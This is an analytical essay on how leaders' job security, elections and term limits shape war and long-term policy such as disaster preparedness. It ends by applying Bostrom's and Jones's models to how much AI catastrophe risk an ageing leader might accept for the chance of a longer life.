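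Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, used this reasoning to predict that insecure leaders would be less likely to become targets, and their data supported this prediction. They noted that this could explain why diversionary wars are so hard to find, because governments that see the danger may avoid giving an insecure leader an opportunity.

Their explanation requires an insecure leader to benefit from being in a conflict, but they found that the risk of becoming a target had no clear effect on a leader's hold on office. Rivals may leave insecure leaders alone for other reasons. They might wait for a weak leader to fall, much as domestic opponents wait for an old dictator to die, or they may doubt that he could carry out any concession they forced on him.

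Chiozza and Goemans also describe an earlier study by Gelpi and Grieco, in which governments were more likely to target leaders who had been in office for a short time. New leaders are often insecure as well as inexperienced. If rivals want to test new leaders but avoid insecure ones, the two effects could partly cancel out in a simple comparison.

A leader can also demand more for peace because he fears being punished for making it. In the territorial dispute, if officers would probably overthrow him for giving up land, and this risk is as bad for him as losing 15 units, he will again need a share of at least 55. An elected leader who makes an unpopular concession may lose the next election and retire comfortably, but a dictator may go to prison or die. On this argument, concessions are more dangerous for dictators, even though they are less likely to lose office in an ordinary year. But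 a dictator who controls the army and the press may be able to give up a province without consequences, so dictators do not necessarily bargain harder.

### Retirement and overthrow

*Leaders and International Conflict* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2011) distinguishes regular removal, after which a leader can expect a safe retirement, from forcible removal, after which he can expect exile, prison or death. This distinction explains much of the earlier puzzle about defeat. The table shows where leaders were a year after a war or a lesser international crisis ended.

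| Outcome | Leaders | Still in power | Left office safely | Exiled, imprisoned or killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won a war | 45 | 40 | 2 | 3 |
| Drew a war | 55 | 49 | 4 | 0 |
| Lost a war | 49 | 25 | 3 | 19 |
| Won a crisis | 152 | 133 | 13 | 4 |
| Drew a crisis | 189 | 168 | 14 | 4 |
| Lost a crisis | 127 | 103 | 10 | 13 |

The few leaders missing from the last three columns died naturally. About 39% of leaders who lost a war were in exile or prison within a year, compared with 7% of those who won one. These counts don't show who removed the leaders, and the victorious enemy may have driven some of them out. But losing a war didn't make a safe exit much more common. Since most leaders leave office by regular means, an average over all exits can hide a large increase in forcible exits.

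Chiozza and Goemans then estimated how conflict affected each kind of removal, adjusting for the fact that some countries are more dangerous for their leaders than others. Defeat in war multiplied the risk of forcible removal at any given moment by about 18 (with a margin of error from about 10 to 35), but had no clear effect on regular removal. Defeat in a crisis short of war nearly quadrupled the risk of forcible removal.

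The effects seemed especially large for autocrats. A crisis victory lowered an autocrat's risk of forcible removal by almost 90%, while a crisis defeat multiplied it by nearly seven. Defeat in war multiplied it by about 39, though the true figure could be anywhere from 13 to over 100. Estimates for democracies are even less reliable because hardly any democratic leaders were forcibly removed. Some combinations had so few cases that Chiozza and Goemans had to use a special method to keep the estimates from becoming infinite.

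Overall, a leader who challenged another state had about a 70% lower risk of forcible removal. Conflict may protect leaders, perhaps by keeping the army busy or giving them an excuse to arrest opponents. It could also be that leaders challenge other states when they are already confident of the army's loyalty.

### Do leaders who fear overthrow start more conflicts?

Chiozza and Goemans used a two-stage method similar to the one in their 2003 study, but this time they estimated the risks of regular and forcible removal from office separately. A higher risk of regular removal made leaders less likely to start a conflict, as before (coefficient −2.10), while a higher risk of forcible removal made them more likely to start one (coefficient 0.41).

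Coefficients from this kind of model are easier to understand when applied to a hypothetical leader with a 2% yearly chance of starting a conflict. If his risk of forcible removal rose from 2% to 10% and nothing else changed, his chance of starting a conflict would double to about 4%. If his risk of regular removal rose from 10% to 15% instead, his chance of starting a conflict would fall to about 0.5%.

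The finding about overthrow is what gambling for resurrection predicts, but it is fragile. The coefficient's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 1.21. At the bottom, the invented leader's chance of starting a conflict would hardly change, and at the top it would rise from 2% to about 13%. The interval also depends on a correction for bias in the simulations used to calculate it. The bias was large, so Chiozza and Goemans had good reason to correct for it, but a simple interval based on the same standard error would run from about −0.16 to 0.98 and include zero.

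The finding about regular removal is statistically much stronger, but its direction is more plausible than its size. It is hard to believe that a rise of five percentage points in the risk of losing an election could prevent three quarters of the conflicts a leader would otherwise start. In the same model, parliamentary democracies were far more likely to start conflicts than autocracies with the same risk of regular removal. But regular removal is common in democracies and rare in autocracies, so the data contain few cases where the two had a similar risk. When two factors are this closely correlated, a model can produce large effects in opposite directions that nearly cancel out.

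The effect of conflict on a leader's risk of overthrow is also uncertain, because two models from the same book seem to disagree. In the two-stage model, leaders who were more likely to start a conflict had a higher risk of forcible removal, while the other model found a lower risk for leaders who had challenged another state. These results could both be true if the tensions that lead to conflict endanger a leader and fighting reduces the danger. But we can't settle the question by choosing the model that fits the theory.

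### A risk that nobody observes

These studies all estimate a leader's risk of removal from public facts such as growth, regime type and time in office, but leaders act on their own sense of that risk, which may be quite different. A dictator might know that his chief of staff has been meeting other officers in secret, or he might feel safe the day before a coup. If he starts a war because of a plot that never appears in the historical record, researchers will probably count him as a secure leader who started a war.

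In the 2011 model, a randomly chosen leader-year that ended in forcible removal has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen one that didn't about 79% of the time. The figure for regular removal is 75%, and guessing would give 50%. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing large groups of leaders, but they are often wrong about individuals.

Conflict is even harder to predict because it is so rare. The 2003 model classified 96.5% of leader-years correctly when predicting who would initiate a crisis. But its other statistics imply that leaders initiated crises in only about 3.5% of leader-years, so always predicting no crisis would have been just as accurate.

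Both kinds of error affect the comparison between caution and gambling. A leader's risk of regular removal is often fairly easy to estimate, because researchers know how long leaders in a country tend to last. The risk of a coup or revolt is harder to estimate because it depends more on secrets. Random error in a measure usually makes its effect look smaller, so the risk of forcible removal could have a stronger effect than the weak result suggests. That result could also be due to chance, since the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

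### Caution at moderate risk, gambling at extreme risk

We can use the 2011 estimates to see how insecure an autocrat must be before a crisis is a good way to avoid overthrow. Suppose that he wants only to get through the next year without being forcibly removed, that the crisis must end in victory or defeat, and that the estimates measure how each outcome would affect his risk of removal. Victory would reduce that risk by 88%, and defeat would multiply it by 6.8. The table shows the chance of victory at which the crisis would leave his overall risk unchanged.

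| Yearly chance of forcible removal without a crisis | Chance of victory needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 85% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 60% | 45% |
| 90% | 13% |

If the autocrat's risk of overthrow is 5%, defeat would raise it to about 29%, while victory could lower it by only 5 percentage points, so he should start a crisis only if he is very likely to win. If the risk is 90%, defeat could add only 10 points, but victory would reduce it to about 25%, so he should accept very poor odds. These figures are rough because they ignore draws and treat the estimated effects as causal, but they show that a leader can be quite insecure and still have good reason to be careful.

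Few leaders are likely to face a 60% yearly chance of overthrow, let alone 90%. Most insecure leaders would therefore be in the cautious part of the table, which fits the 2003 finding, but a few desperate ones could still gamble. A study that compares leaders at low, medium and high risk may include too few desperate ones to detect them reliably.

Winning a conflict seems to do little to keep an elected leader in office. In the 2011 estimates for all leaders, those who had won a crisis had a 37% lower risk of regular removal than leaders who had not been in one, and those who had lost one had a 44% lower risk. Neither figure is quite statistically significant. Leaders probably get into crises when their position at home is already strong, which would make both outcomes look beneficial. Based on these figures, an elected leader has little reason to think that victory in particular would save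 his job, and defeat might deprive him of a safe retirement.

Insecurity can also make it harder for a leader to fight. A ruler who suspects his generals may not want to give them a victorious army, and one who expects a revolt may need his soldiers at home. He could still gamble by arresting the generals or promising money he doesn't have. A leader who starts no wars may therefore be taking large risks that don't appear in data on international conflict.

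## Elections, term limits and short-term policy in democracies

A leader who is up for re-election next year has good reason to do things voters will notice by then. If the constitution bars him from running again, he has much less reason to please them and less to fear from doing something they hate. Elections can therefore lead a government to neglect the future, but they can also deter it from starting wars.

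### Spending before an election

Suppose a government cuts taxes by $100 per household in an election year, then raises them by $130 a year later to recover the money. Each household loses $30 overall. But if the cut raises the government's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, and winning brings four years in office, the government gains an expected 0.2 years of power, or about ten weeks. When governments loosen budgets before an election and tighten them afterward, economists call it a political budget cycle.

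There are two common explanations of why voters would reward it. They may judge a government on recent conditions and forget what happened after the last election, so the same trick can work every time. Or they may understand the trick but be unable to see how well the government manages money. Because a competent government can provide more from the same taxes, voters treat visible generosity as a sign of competence, and even good governments overspend on things voters can see. Maintenance and other less visible work then get less money. If the second explanation is right, the cycle should be weaker where voters can check the full accounts before they vote.

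A final-term leader gains little from such spending unless he wants his party to win. He might therefore manage the budget better than a leader seeking re-election, or he might stop trying.

### Relief and preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward a president's party both for preparing for natural disasters, through measures such as flood defences, firefighter training and earthquake planning, and for paying out money after them. For the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they compared the party's vote share in about 3,100 counties with federal spending in each county during the three years before each vote. They allowed for disaster damage, lasting differences between counties and national swings between elections.

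Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, and that each $27,000 of relief won one extra vote. The estimated effect of the same increase in preparedness spending was slightly negative, and the top of its 95% confidence interval was a gain of only about 0.1 points.

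Healy and Malhotra then estimated the value of preparedness by comparing damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. Raising preparedness spending by 1% cost about $6.7 million nationally and reduced damage by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion over the three years before each of the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections, so the saving was about $49 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Assuming the investments lose 6% of their effect each year and future savings count for 4% less each year, the total saving is about $15 for each dollar spent.

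These estimates are imprecise. Given their standard error, a dollar of preparedness could have saved between about $1.60 and $13 in one cycle, though even the lower figure exceeds the cost. The estimates are also averages for projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on its list would probably save less.

From 1985 to 2004, the government still spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, compared with $195 million on preparedness. Between the 1988 and 2004 election cycles, relief rose from $5 to $68 per person, while preparedness fell from $1.41 to $0.53, not counting grants to fire departments that were mostly a response to terrorism. A county where the president's party had done one percentage point better at the previous election also received about 1.8% more relief.

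Healy and Malhotra call the voters myopic, but their results don't fit the idea that voters remember only the last few months. Relief spending had about the same effect on votes whether they measured it over one year or three. Preparedness projects won no votes even when they started and finished within a single presidential term, so that the president could claim all the credit.

Who received the money seemed to matter more. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would have rewarded that kind of preparedness spending. Voters may have failed to reward preparedness as much because the money went to public goods as because the benefits lay in the future.

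Spending on AI safety resembles preparedness in several of these ways. Its benefits are collective, and if it works, a government can't show voters the accident it prevented. It is harder to justify with numbers, because researchers can use past floods to estimate what a levee saves, but they have no record of AI catastrophes. A president who neglects levees can try to win voters back with generous relief after a flood, but he couldn't do that after an AI catastrophe that killed nearly everyone.

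### Impatience or distrust

Voters might also refuse to pay for future benefits because they doubt the benefits will arrive. The citizen in the earlier sea-wall example would pay one unit today only for at least a 42% chance of saving three units in 15 years. Suppose the wall is certain to work if finished, but each election carries a 20% chance that a new government will divert the money. The chance that the project survives four elections is 0.8^4, or 41%, so the citizen refuses to pay, and a pollster could easily mistake that refusal for impatience.

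Such distrust can be reasonable. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005.

An experiment could separate impatience from distrust of future governments by offering people the same benefit on the same date and changing only how likely those governments are to deliver it. If people were merely impatient, a stronger guarantee would make little difference. The disaster data can't provide this test, but they suggest that distrust isn't the whole explanation, because projects completed within one term still won no votes even though they didn't depend on a later government.

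Voters may also not know what preparedness achieves. WashU's *Preparation versus relief understanding public support for natural disaster spending* (2021), a university report on research by its own staff, attributes opposition to preparedness mainly to missing information or misconceptions about its advantages over relief, rather than to a lack of experience with disasters. A patient voter who trusts the government could still prefer relief if they have never heard that a dollar of preparedness might save $15.

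In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won 64% of the vote statewide and 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the work would take place elsewhere. Supporters had cited Katrina in their ballot argument. This suggests that voters will pay for a future collective benefit when they can picture the danger, but their sense of the danger may fade. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. Part of that drop must come from counting one answer instead of two, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it.

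### What might help

If voters overlook preparedness because they can't see it, governments could make it more visible. Project Impact, an American programme of the late 1990s, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic presidential vote shifted 1.9 points further towards the party in these communities' counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. Any electoral benefit did not save the programme, which the next administration cancelled in 2001.

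Governments could also give some of the money directly to households, perhaps to strengthen their roofs or raise their houses above flood level. This would take advantage of voters' apparent preference for direct payments, but it wouldn't work for protection that people can only have collectively, such as a levee or a safe AI system.

Distrust requires a different solution, because voters need some assurance that the next government will keep paying. In the sea-wall example, if an independent agency reduced the risk of diversion at each election from 20% to 5%, the project's chance of surviving four elections would rise to 81% (0.95^4), and the citizen would gladly pay. Central banks are the best-known agencies of this kind. The US Congress gave the Federal Reserve's governors 14-year terms so they would outlast the president who appointed them.

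It would be harder to protect spending on preparation for a rare catastrophe in this way. A central bank has a fairly clear goal, and the public can see within a few years whether inflation is under control. An agency that prepares for a disaster might do excellent work or none at all for twenty years, and the public couldn't tell the difference. It would also need money from the legislature every year, which a central bank usually doesn't.

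Some countries have tried a weaker measure, appointing a commissioner to speak for future generations. Wales created such a post in a 2015 law. The commissioner can review public bodies' work and recommend changes but can't block their decisions. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. A commissioner may help when voters and ministers lack information, but can't do much about distrust if a later parliament can leave the post empty. It is also hard to know whether these offices change policy, since we can't observe what the same government would have done without one.

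### Elections and the timing of wars

Elections seem to have a more useful effect on war. *Election Cycles and War* (Gaubatz, 1991) found that over the previous 200 years, democracies got into relatively more wars early in the election cycle and fewer late in it. We would expect the opposite if leaders commonly started wars to win elections.

The result could mean that elections delay wars rather than prevent them. If a president postpones a war from the last year of one term to the first year of the next, the country has fewer wars before elections but just as many in total. The timing could also arise because rivals test new leaders, as earlier studies suggested, or because prime ministers who expect a war call an election before it starts.

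In parliamentary democracies, the date of the next election is often uncertain. *Flexible Election Timing and International Conflict* estimated how likely an election was in 17 of these countries from the 1950s to 2001, based on factors such as whether the government had a majority. Governments were less likely to start hostile disputes when an election was more likely by this estimate. This is better evidence than a count of years since the last vote, although a government that is close to losing its majority may also be too weak to start a dispute.

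American presidents may be an exception. *War and the Re-election Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2012) describes several studies in which the United States was more likely to use force shortly before an election. In one, by Hess and Orphanides, the chance of war in a given year between 1953 and 1988 rose from about 30% to 60% when there was a recession and the president could still run again. Such high figures must reflect a broad definition of war. Other researchers have criticised these studies, and attempts to repeat them with different measures or periods have had mixed results.

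### Leaders in their final term

If the prospect of an election restrains leaders, they should become more aggressive once they can't stand again. But if leaders start wars to win votes, a final term should make them more peaceful. Zeigler and colleagues tested these predictions on 48 democracies with term limits between 1976 and 2000. Each of their 7,381 observations covered one of these democracies and another country in a single year. They included only neighbouring countries and pairs with a major power, since most other pairs are unlikely to fight.

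On average, final-term leaders were 0.6 percentage points more likely to start a militarized dispute with a given country in a given year, an increase equal to more than half the overall rate of 1%. For a leader dealing with eight such countries, the extra risk would add up to nearly 5 percentage points a year.

The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. At a 1% rate, the data included only about 74 disputes. In the main model, the effect was significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval included a small reduction in conflict. The effect was clearer in a second model, which allowed some pairs of countries to be more hostile than others. There, the odds of starting a dispute were about 60% higher in a final term, with a plausible range of roughly 20% to 115%.

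Zeigler and colleagues also found that the economy mattered. The table shows the odds of starting a dispute that their estimates imply, relative to the odds for a leader who can stand again in a good economy.

| Leader | Output at or above its trend | Output below its trend |
|---|---|---|
| Can stand again | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Final term | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Leaders who could stand again started more disputes when the economy was weak, while final-term leaders did not. This fits the theory that some leaders who could stand again wanted to distract voters. Even then, they seemed no more aggressive than final-term leaders. Zeigler and colleagues call these periods recessions, although an economy can be below its trend and still be growing. They found similar results when they counted only years in which the economy shrank.

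Countries that allow only one term complicate the comparison. Mexico, for example, has barred presidents from re-election since 1917, so every Mexican president in the data is in a final term. If such countries had more or fewer disputes for other reasons, the difference could distort the estimated effect of term limits. Comparing first and second terms in countries that allow two would avoid much of this problem.

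The table shows the estimated chance of a militarized dispute between two countries in a given year. Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2015) report this comparison in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace*, using data from their 2014 study of 177 countries from 1816 to 2001.

| Pair of countries | Chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% |
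| Two democracies, at least one with a first-term leader who faces a limit | 0.24% |
| Two democracies, at least one with a final-term leader | 0.53% |
| Two autocracies | 0.57% |
| One democracy and one autocracy | 0.63% |

Democracies rarely fight each other, but this peace seems to disappear when one of the leaders can't stand for re-election. The yearly risk of a dispute is more than twice as high with a final-term leader (0.53%) as with a first-term one (0.24%), and about the same as between two autocracies. Disputes are still very rare, and the difference amounts to about one extra dispute every 345 years for a given pair of democracies.

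These figures don't show who started the disputes, and other governments may treat final-term leaders differently. Conconi and colleagues describe a study by Haynes of disputes that presidential democracies started after the Second World War. The study found that presidents who couldn't stand again made less effective threats, because their targets doubted them and were more likely to resist. A dispute could therefore follow because a rival refused to back down, even if the president was no more eager to fight than other presidents. Zeigler and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether final-term leaders became targets more often.

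Final-term leaders have also won re-election, and they are a few years older and more experienced than first-term leaders. Potter found that American administrations get into fewer crises as they gain time in office, which suggests that experience counteracts the final-term effect. If so, either no longer facing voters has a larger effect than the raw comparison shows, or the United States is again an exception.

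### Why the voters' check might work

Conconi and colleagues explain their results with a prisoner's dilemma in which leaders ignore part of the cost of war. In an invented example, two countries each get 100 units per term while at peace. If one launches a surprise attack, it gains 40 and spends 30, so it ends that term with 110. From then on, both countries fight and each gets 70 per term.

Suppose everyone gives each term half the weight of the one before it, so that all future terms together count as much as the present one. Citizens of the attacking country gain 10 now and lose the equivalent of 30 later, so they prefer peace. A leader who feels only half the cost of war gains 25 now and loses 15 later, for a net gain of 10, so he attacks.

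Voters can prevent the attack if they would remove him for it. If another term would later be worth 24 units to him, he values it at 12 today, which is more than he would gain from attacking. In his final term, he has no further term to lose, so he attacks.

The threat also depends on his chance of re-election if he keeps the peace. If that chance is 50%, he gives up only 6 units of expected office by attacking, so he attacks. He stays peaceful only if the chance is above 10/12, or 83%. This could be why a weak economy was associated with more disputes only among leaders who could stand again. In *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which democratic leaders generally avoid disputes unless their risk of removal is unusually high.

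But Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders with a higher risk of regular removal started fewer conflicts. This may be consistent with the final-term results because an insecure leader can still lose his job by making a mistake, while a final-term leader will lose it anyway. The invented leader would be an exception because he gains so much from attacking. Most real leaders probably gain far less from a war, so even a modest chance of re-election may be worth protecting.

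Elections can also worsen cooperation between countries. In the 2017 version of *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, Conconi and colleagues mention an earlier model of trade and environmental agreements in which two leaders help each other win re-election at the expense of good policy. In that model, term limits can improve cooperation, because a leader who can't stand again doesn't need the help. Abolishing term limits therefore wouldn't necessarily improve foreign policy in general, and it would remove one of the main obstacles to a leader who wants to stay in power for life.

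### Democratic and autocratic horizons

Autocrats usually stay in office longer than democratic leaders. Chiozza and Goemans (2003) estimated leaders' peacetime risks of losing office. If those risks stayed constant, an autocrat could expect about 15 years in office and a democratic leader about six. Leaders who cared only about their time in office would then give a harm 15 years away about 35% of its full weight in an autocracy and 6% in a democracy.

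These averages hide large differences. A dictator who expects a coup within months has a shorter horizon than a president who has just won a four-year term. Democratic leaders also usually retire safely at home, where they may have to live with the results of their policies. And a leader with a long horizon can plan a war as well as a levee. Pairs of autocracies had more than three times the dispute risk of pairs of democracies without term limits, even though autocrats could expect more years in power.

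A party in a democracy can also have a longer horizon than its leader. An American president in the last year of a second term is about to leave office, but his party's next candidate is running that same year and may have to deal with what he leaves behind. In Cameroon, by contrast, as long as Paul Biya leaves the vice presidency empty, no one around him can count on governing after him.

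## AI-enabled life extension as a personal stake

Winning a war can keep a leader in office, but it can't slow or reverse his ageing. Very powerful AI might, if it sped up medicine enough. A leader who gambled on it would have a longer time horizon than he started with if the gamble succeeded, but would die along with everyone else if it failed.

AI-enabled life extension changes which leaders have reason to gamble. The old, secure king of the earlier examples needed about a 95% chance of winning before he would fight for a safer throne. If success would instead cut his yearly risk of death from 15% to 1 in 1,400, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old, his yearly chance of leaving office, whether by death or removal, would fall from about 16% to about 1%. He would then gamble with only a 7% chance of success. The insecure 45-year-old president would have gone to war with a 21% chance of success,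 but he would need a 99% chance to gamble for a longer life if he cares only about his time in office. He would gain almost nothing, because his rivals would still have a 25% chance of removing him each year. He has far more to gain if he also values the decades he could live after leaving office.

### Whether to launch

In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates how much risk of catastrophe would be worth accepting for a longer life. By superintelligence he means, roughly, AI far more capable than people. He considers only the interests of people now alive, not those of future generations. He also treats the launch date as a single choice for the whole world and doesn't model rulers, so applying his models to one leader's self-interest extends his work.

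Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. A patient who refuses the surgery is safer today but will die of the disease.

His simplest test compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that success would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. This gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the risk of catastrophe is x, launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. In terms of the acceptance threshold, the status quo is worth 40, success 1,400 and failure 0, so a 3% chance of success is enough.

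The figure of 1,400 years is rough, but the answer hardly depends on it. According to the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023, a 20-year-old man has a 0.12% chance of dying within a year. If that rate never rose, he could expect to live about 810 years, and launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 95%.

Age hardly matters in this test either. A person with 10 years left gains expected years at any risk of death below 99.3%, and a person with 60 years left at any risk below 95.7%. Both thresholds are high because 1,400 years is far more than either person has left.

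When the gain in lifespan is smaller, the acceptable risk of death depends heavily on age. Bostrom calculates that if success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33% for someone with 40 years left. By the same formula, it would be 67% for someone with 10 years left and 25% for someone with 60.

### When to launch

A leader could usually delay launching an AI system without giving it up. If researchers are making the system safer, waiting lowers the risk, but he might die before the launch.

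Let m0 be his yearly death rate before launch, m1 his death rate after a success, P the current catastrophe risk, and r the yearly rate at which that risk falls. A successful launch gives him 1/m1 expected years. We can compare what he gains and loses per year of delay:

- He gains the year itself, plus rP/m1 expected years because the launch has become safer.
- He loses m0(1 − P)/m1 expected years, because he may die first and miss a launch that would have succeeded.

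Waiting stops paying when the two are equal:

1 + rP/m1 = m0(1 − P)/m1.

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in P gives

P = (m0 − m1) / (r + m0).

He should wait until the risk falls to this level, then launch. Bostrom reaches the same rule by finding the launch date that maximises life expectancy. If the risk starts at P0 and the launch level is P, the wait is ln(P0/P)/r years.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls at a rate of 10% a year, and m1 is 1/1,400. The table also shows the ages at which Americans have each death rate, according to the Social Security Administration.

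| Yearly death rate | Launches once the risk is | Wait | Man's age | Woman's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% or less | None | 79 | 82 |
| 2.5% | 19% or less | Under four months | 71 | 75 |
| 0.25% | 1.7% or less | About 24 years | 34 | 47 |

People who would all rather launch than never launch can still disagree by decades about when to do it. At first, a year's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points. That delay is well worth it for the 34-year-old man, who has a 0.25% chance of dying during the year, but not for the 79-year-old, who has a 5% chance.

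The middle row is sensitive to small changes because 19% is close to the starting risk of 20%. The rate r applies continuously, so the risk falls by about 9.5% over a full year. If it fell by exactly 10%, the wait would be about eight months.

Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. A person with a 2.5% death rate who faces a 50% catastrophe risk would launch at once if the risk fell by 1% a year, because waiting would achieve little. He would wait about nine and a half years if the risk fell by 10% a year, but only three if it fell by 63%, because the launch would be fairly safe by then.

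Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a sufficiently powerful system exists, when researchers can study the real thing. He advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Even an old leader could want such a pause. An 80-year-old man with a 5.6% death rate would launch at once if a 20% risk were falling at the rate in the table, but would wait about 16 months if it were falling by 63% a year. A rival close behind could make the pause hard to keep. Bostrom also models safety tests during the pause, which he notes help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

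### What constant mortality leaves out

The simple rule assumes that a person's death rate stays the same until launch. An American man of 71 has a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would give him 40 more years of life if it stayed constant, but he can expect only 14. At 79 the rate is 5%, which implies 20 more years, but he can expect nine. The gap is widest for the young. At 34 the rate is 0.25%, which implies 400 more years, but he can expect 44.

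Because death rates rise with age, the young have a reason to launch sooner than the first table suggests. The rule still works at each moment if we use the death rate for the person's current age, provided that a success would restore people of any age to youthful health. The next table shows the results for American men, with the same starting risk and rate of progress.

| Man's age now | Launches at once if the risk is | Wait if the risk is 20% |
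|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% or less | 21 years |
| 34 | 1.7% or less | 16 years |
| 50 | 4.2% or less | 8.5 years |
| 65 | 14% or less | 2.5 years |
| 80 | 35% or less | None |

The 34-year-old's wait drops from 24 years to 16, because by 50 his risk of death will have doubled. The gap between young and old is still large, but in this example it is a couple of decades at most.

These are national averages, and they include people who are already very ill. A ruler with excellent doctors may have a lower risk of dying than other men his age, and a ruler with a secret cancer will have a much higher risk. The people around a leader could therefore misjudge how much of a hurry he is in.

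Replacing leaders also lengthens the wait. A 50-year-old who stays in power would launch after eight and a half years, when he is 58. If a new 50-year-old always took over, the launch would come only when the risk had fallen to 4.2%, after more than 15 years. Bostrom worries about an extreme version of this, in which the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, so each new group delays again. That would happen only if safety progress were slow or leaders were more cautious than this rule implies, since here the risk eventually falls below the limit for any age.

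### Discounting and the value of extra years

The analysis so far gives a year of life in the 34th century the same weight as next year. If people care less about distant years, the benefit of life extension is worth less to them, while the risk of dying when the AI is launched remains just as near.

Bostrom uses a medium discount rate of 3% a year. He also allows for each extra year adding a little less value than the one before, using a curve from health economics on which a life twice as long is worth about 1.67 times as much. Someone with these preferences would risk death to double their lifespan only if the chance of success were at least 60%. The table shows the highest acceptable risk under these assumptions when the choice is between launching now and never launching.

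| Assumption | 10 years left | 40 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 3% discount rate | 76% | 44% | 34% |
| 3% discount rate and diminishing value | 66% | 35% | 27% |

With discounting, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 undiscounted ones. The limits on acceptable risk fall sharply, and age matters even for the choice between now and never. Old and young people would therefore accept nearly the same risk only if they put almost full weight on life centuries from now, and few people seem to.

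Discounting at rate ρ also changes the timing rule to P = (m0 − m1) / (r + m0 + ρ). At a 3% discount rate, the person with a 5% death rate still immediately launches a system with a 20% risk. The person with a 2.5% death rate waits 2.4 years, compared with under four months without discounting, and the person with a 0.25% death rate waits 27 years, compared with 24.

The effect of discounting can reverse if life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. Bostrom's formula implies that if each year would be twice as good, the person with a 0.25% death rate and a 3% discount rate would wait only a little over four years. As Bostrom notes, the prospect of a better life should tempt poor and miserable people most. It should tempt rulers less, because they already have luxury and good medical care, and superintelligence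 is unlikely to make their ordinary days twice as pleasant.

### How much risk a planner would accept

Economists have studied a similar choice for an imaginary planner who maximises everyone's welfare. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue with AI that could make people very rich but might kill them all. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), compares an economy that grows by 2% a year with one that grows by 10% because of AI but faces a one-off risk of extinction. Jones assumes that everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years.

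The risk the planner accepts depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a common assumption, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average, the limit rises to 29%. With a coefficient of 3, halving the death rate raises the limit from 1.9% to 26.5%.

Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7% when the coefficient is 2, because there is a limit to how much good money can do. That limit doesn't apply to longer life. As Jones puts it, lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. His formula implies that halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26%, even with no extra growth. The same reasoning should apply to a ruler. He already has plenty of money, so he has little reason to risk his life for more, but he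 may have good reason to risk it for extra years.

Jones finds that a planner who puts much more weight on the distant future accepts less risk if AI brings only wealth, but more if it also lengthens lives. With wealth alone, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls from about 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

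That last figure holds only if the planner must choose between now and never. Jones acknowledges that delay may be better until safety work has lowered the risk as far as it can. A planner who cared about thousands of years of human life would lose very little by waiting twenty more years.

### Self-interest and concern for others

Selfish and altruistic decision-makers conflict most clearly over that delay. Suppose the world could launch now at a 20% risk, or in 20 years at a 2.7% risk. We can use American death rates for men to estimate each person's chance of being alive after a successful launch.

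| Whose survival | Launch now | Launch in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 80 | 80% | 2% |
| Man aged 50 | 80% | 77% |
| Man aged 20 | 80% | 93% |
| Humanity | 80% | 97% |

If the 80-year-old considers only himself, he will launch now and impose an extra 17-percentage-point risk of extinction on everyone else. The 20-year-old's interests are much closer to humanity's. Old age therefore makes a selfish leader more willing to take this gamble, regardless of how it affects his willingness to fight a war.

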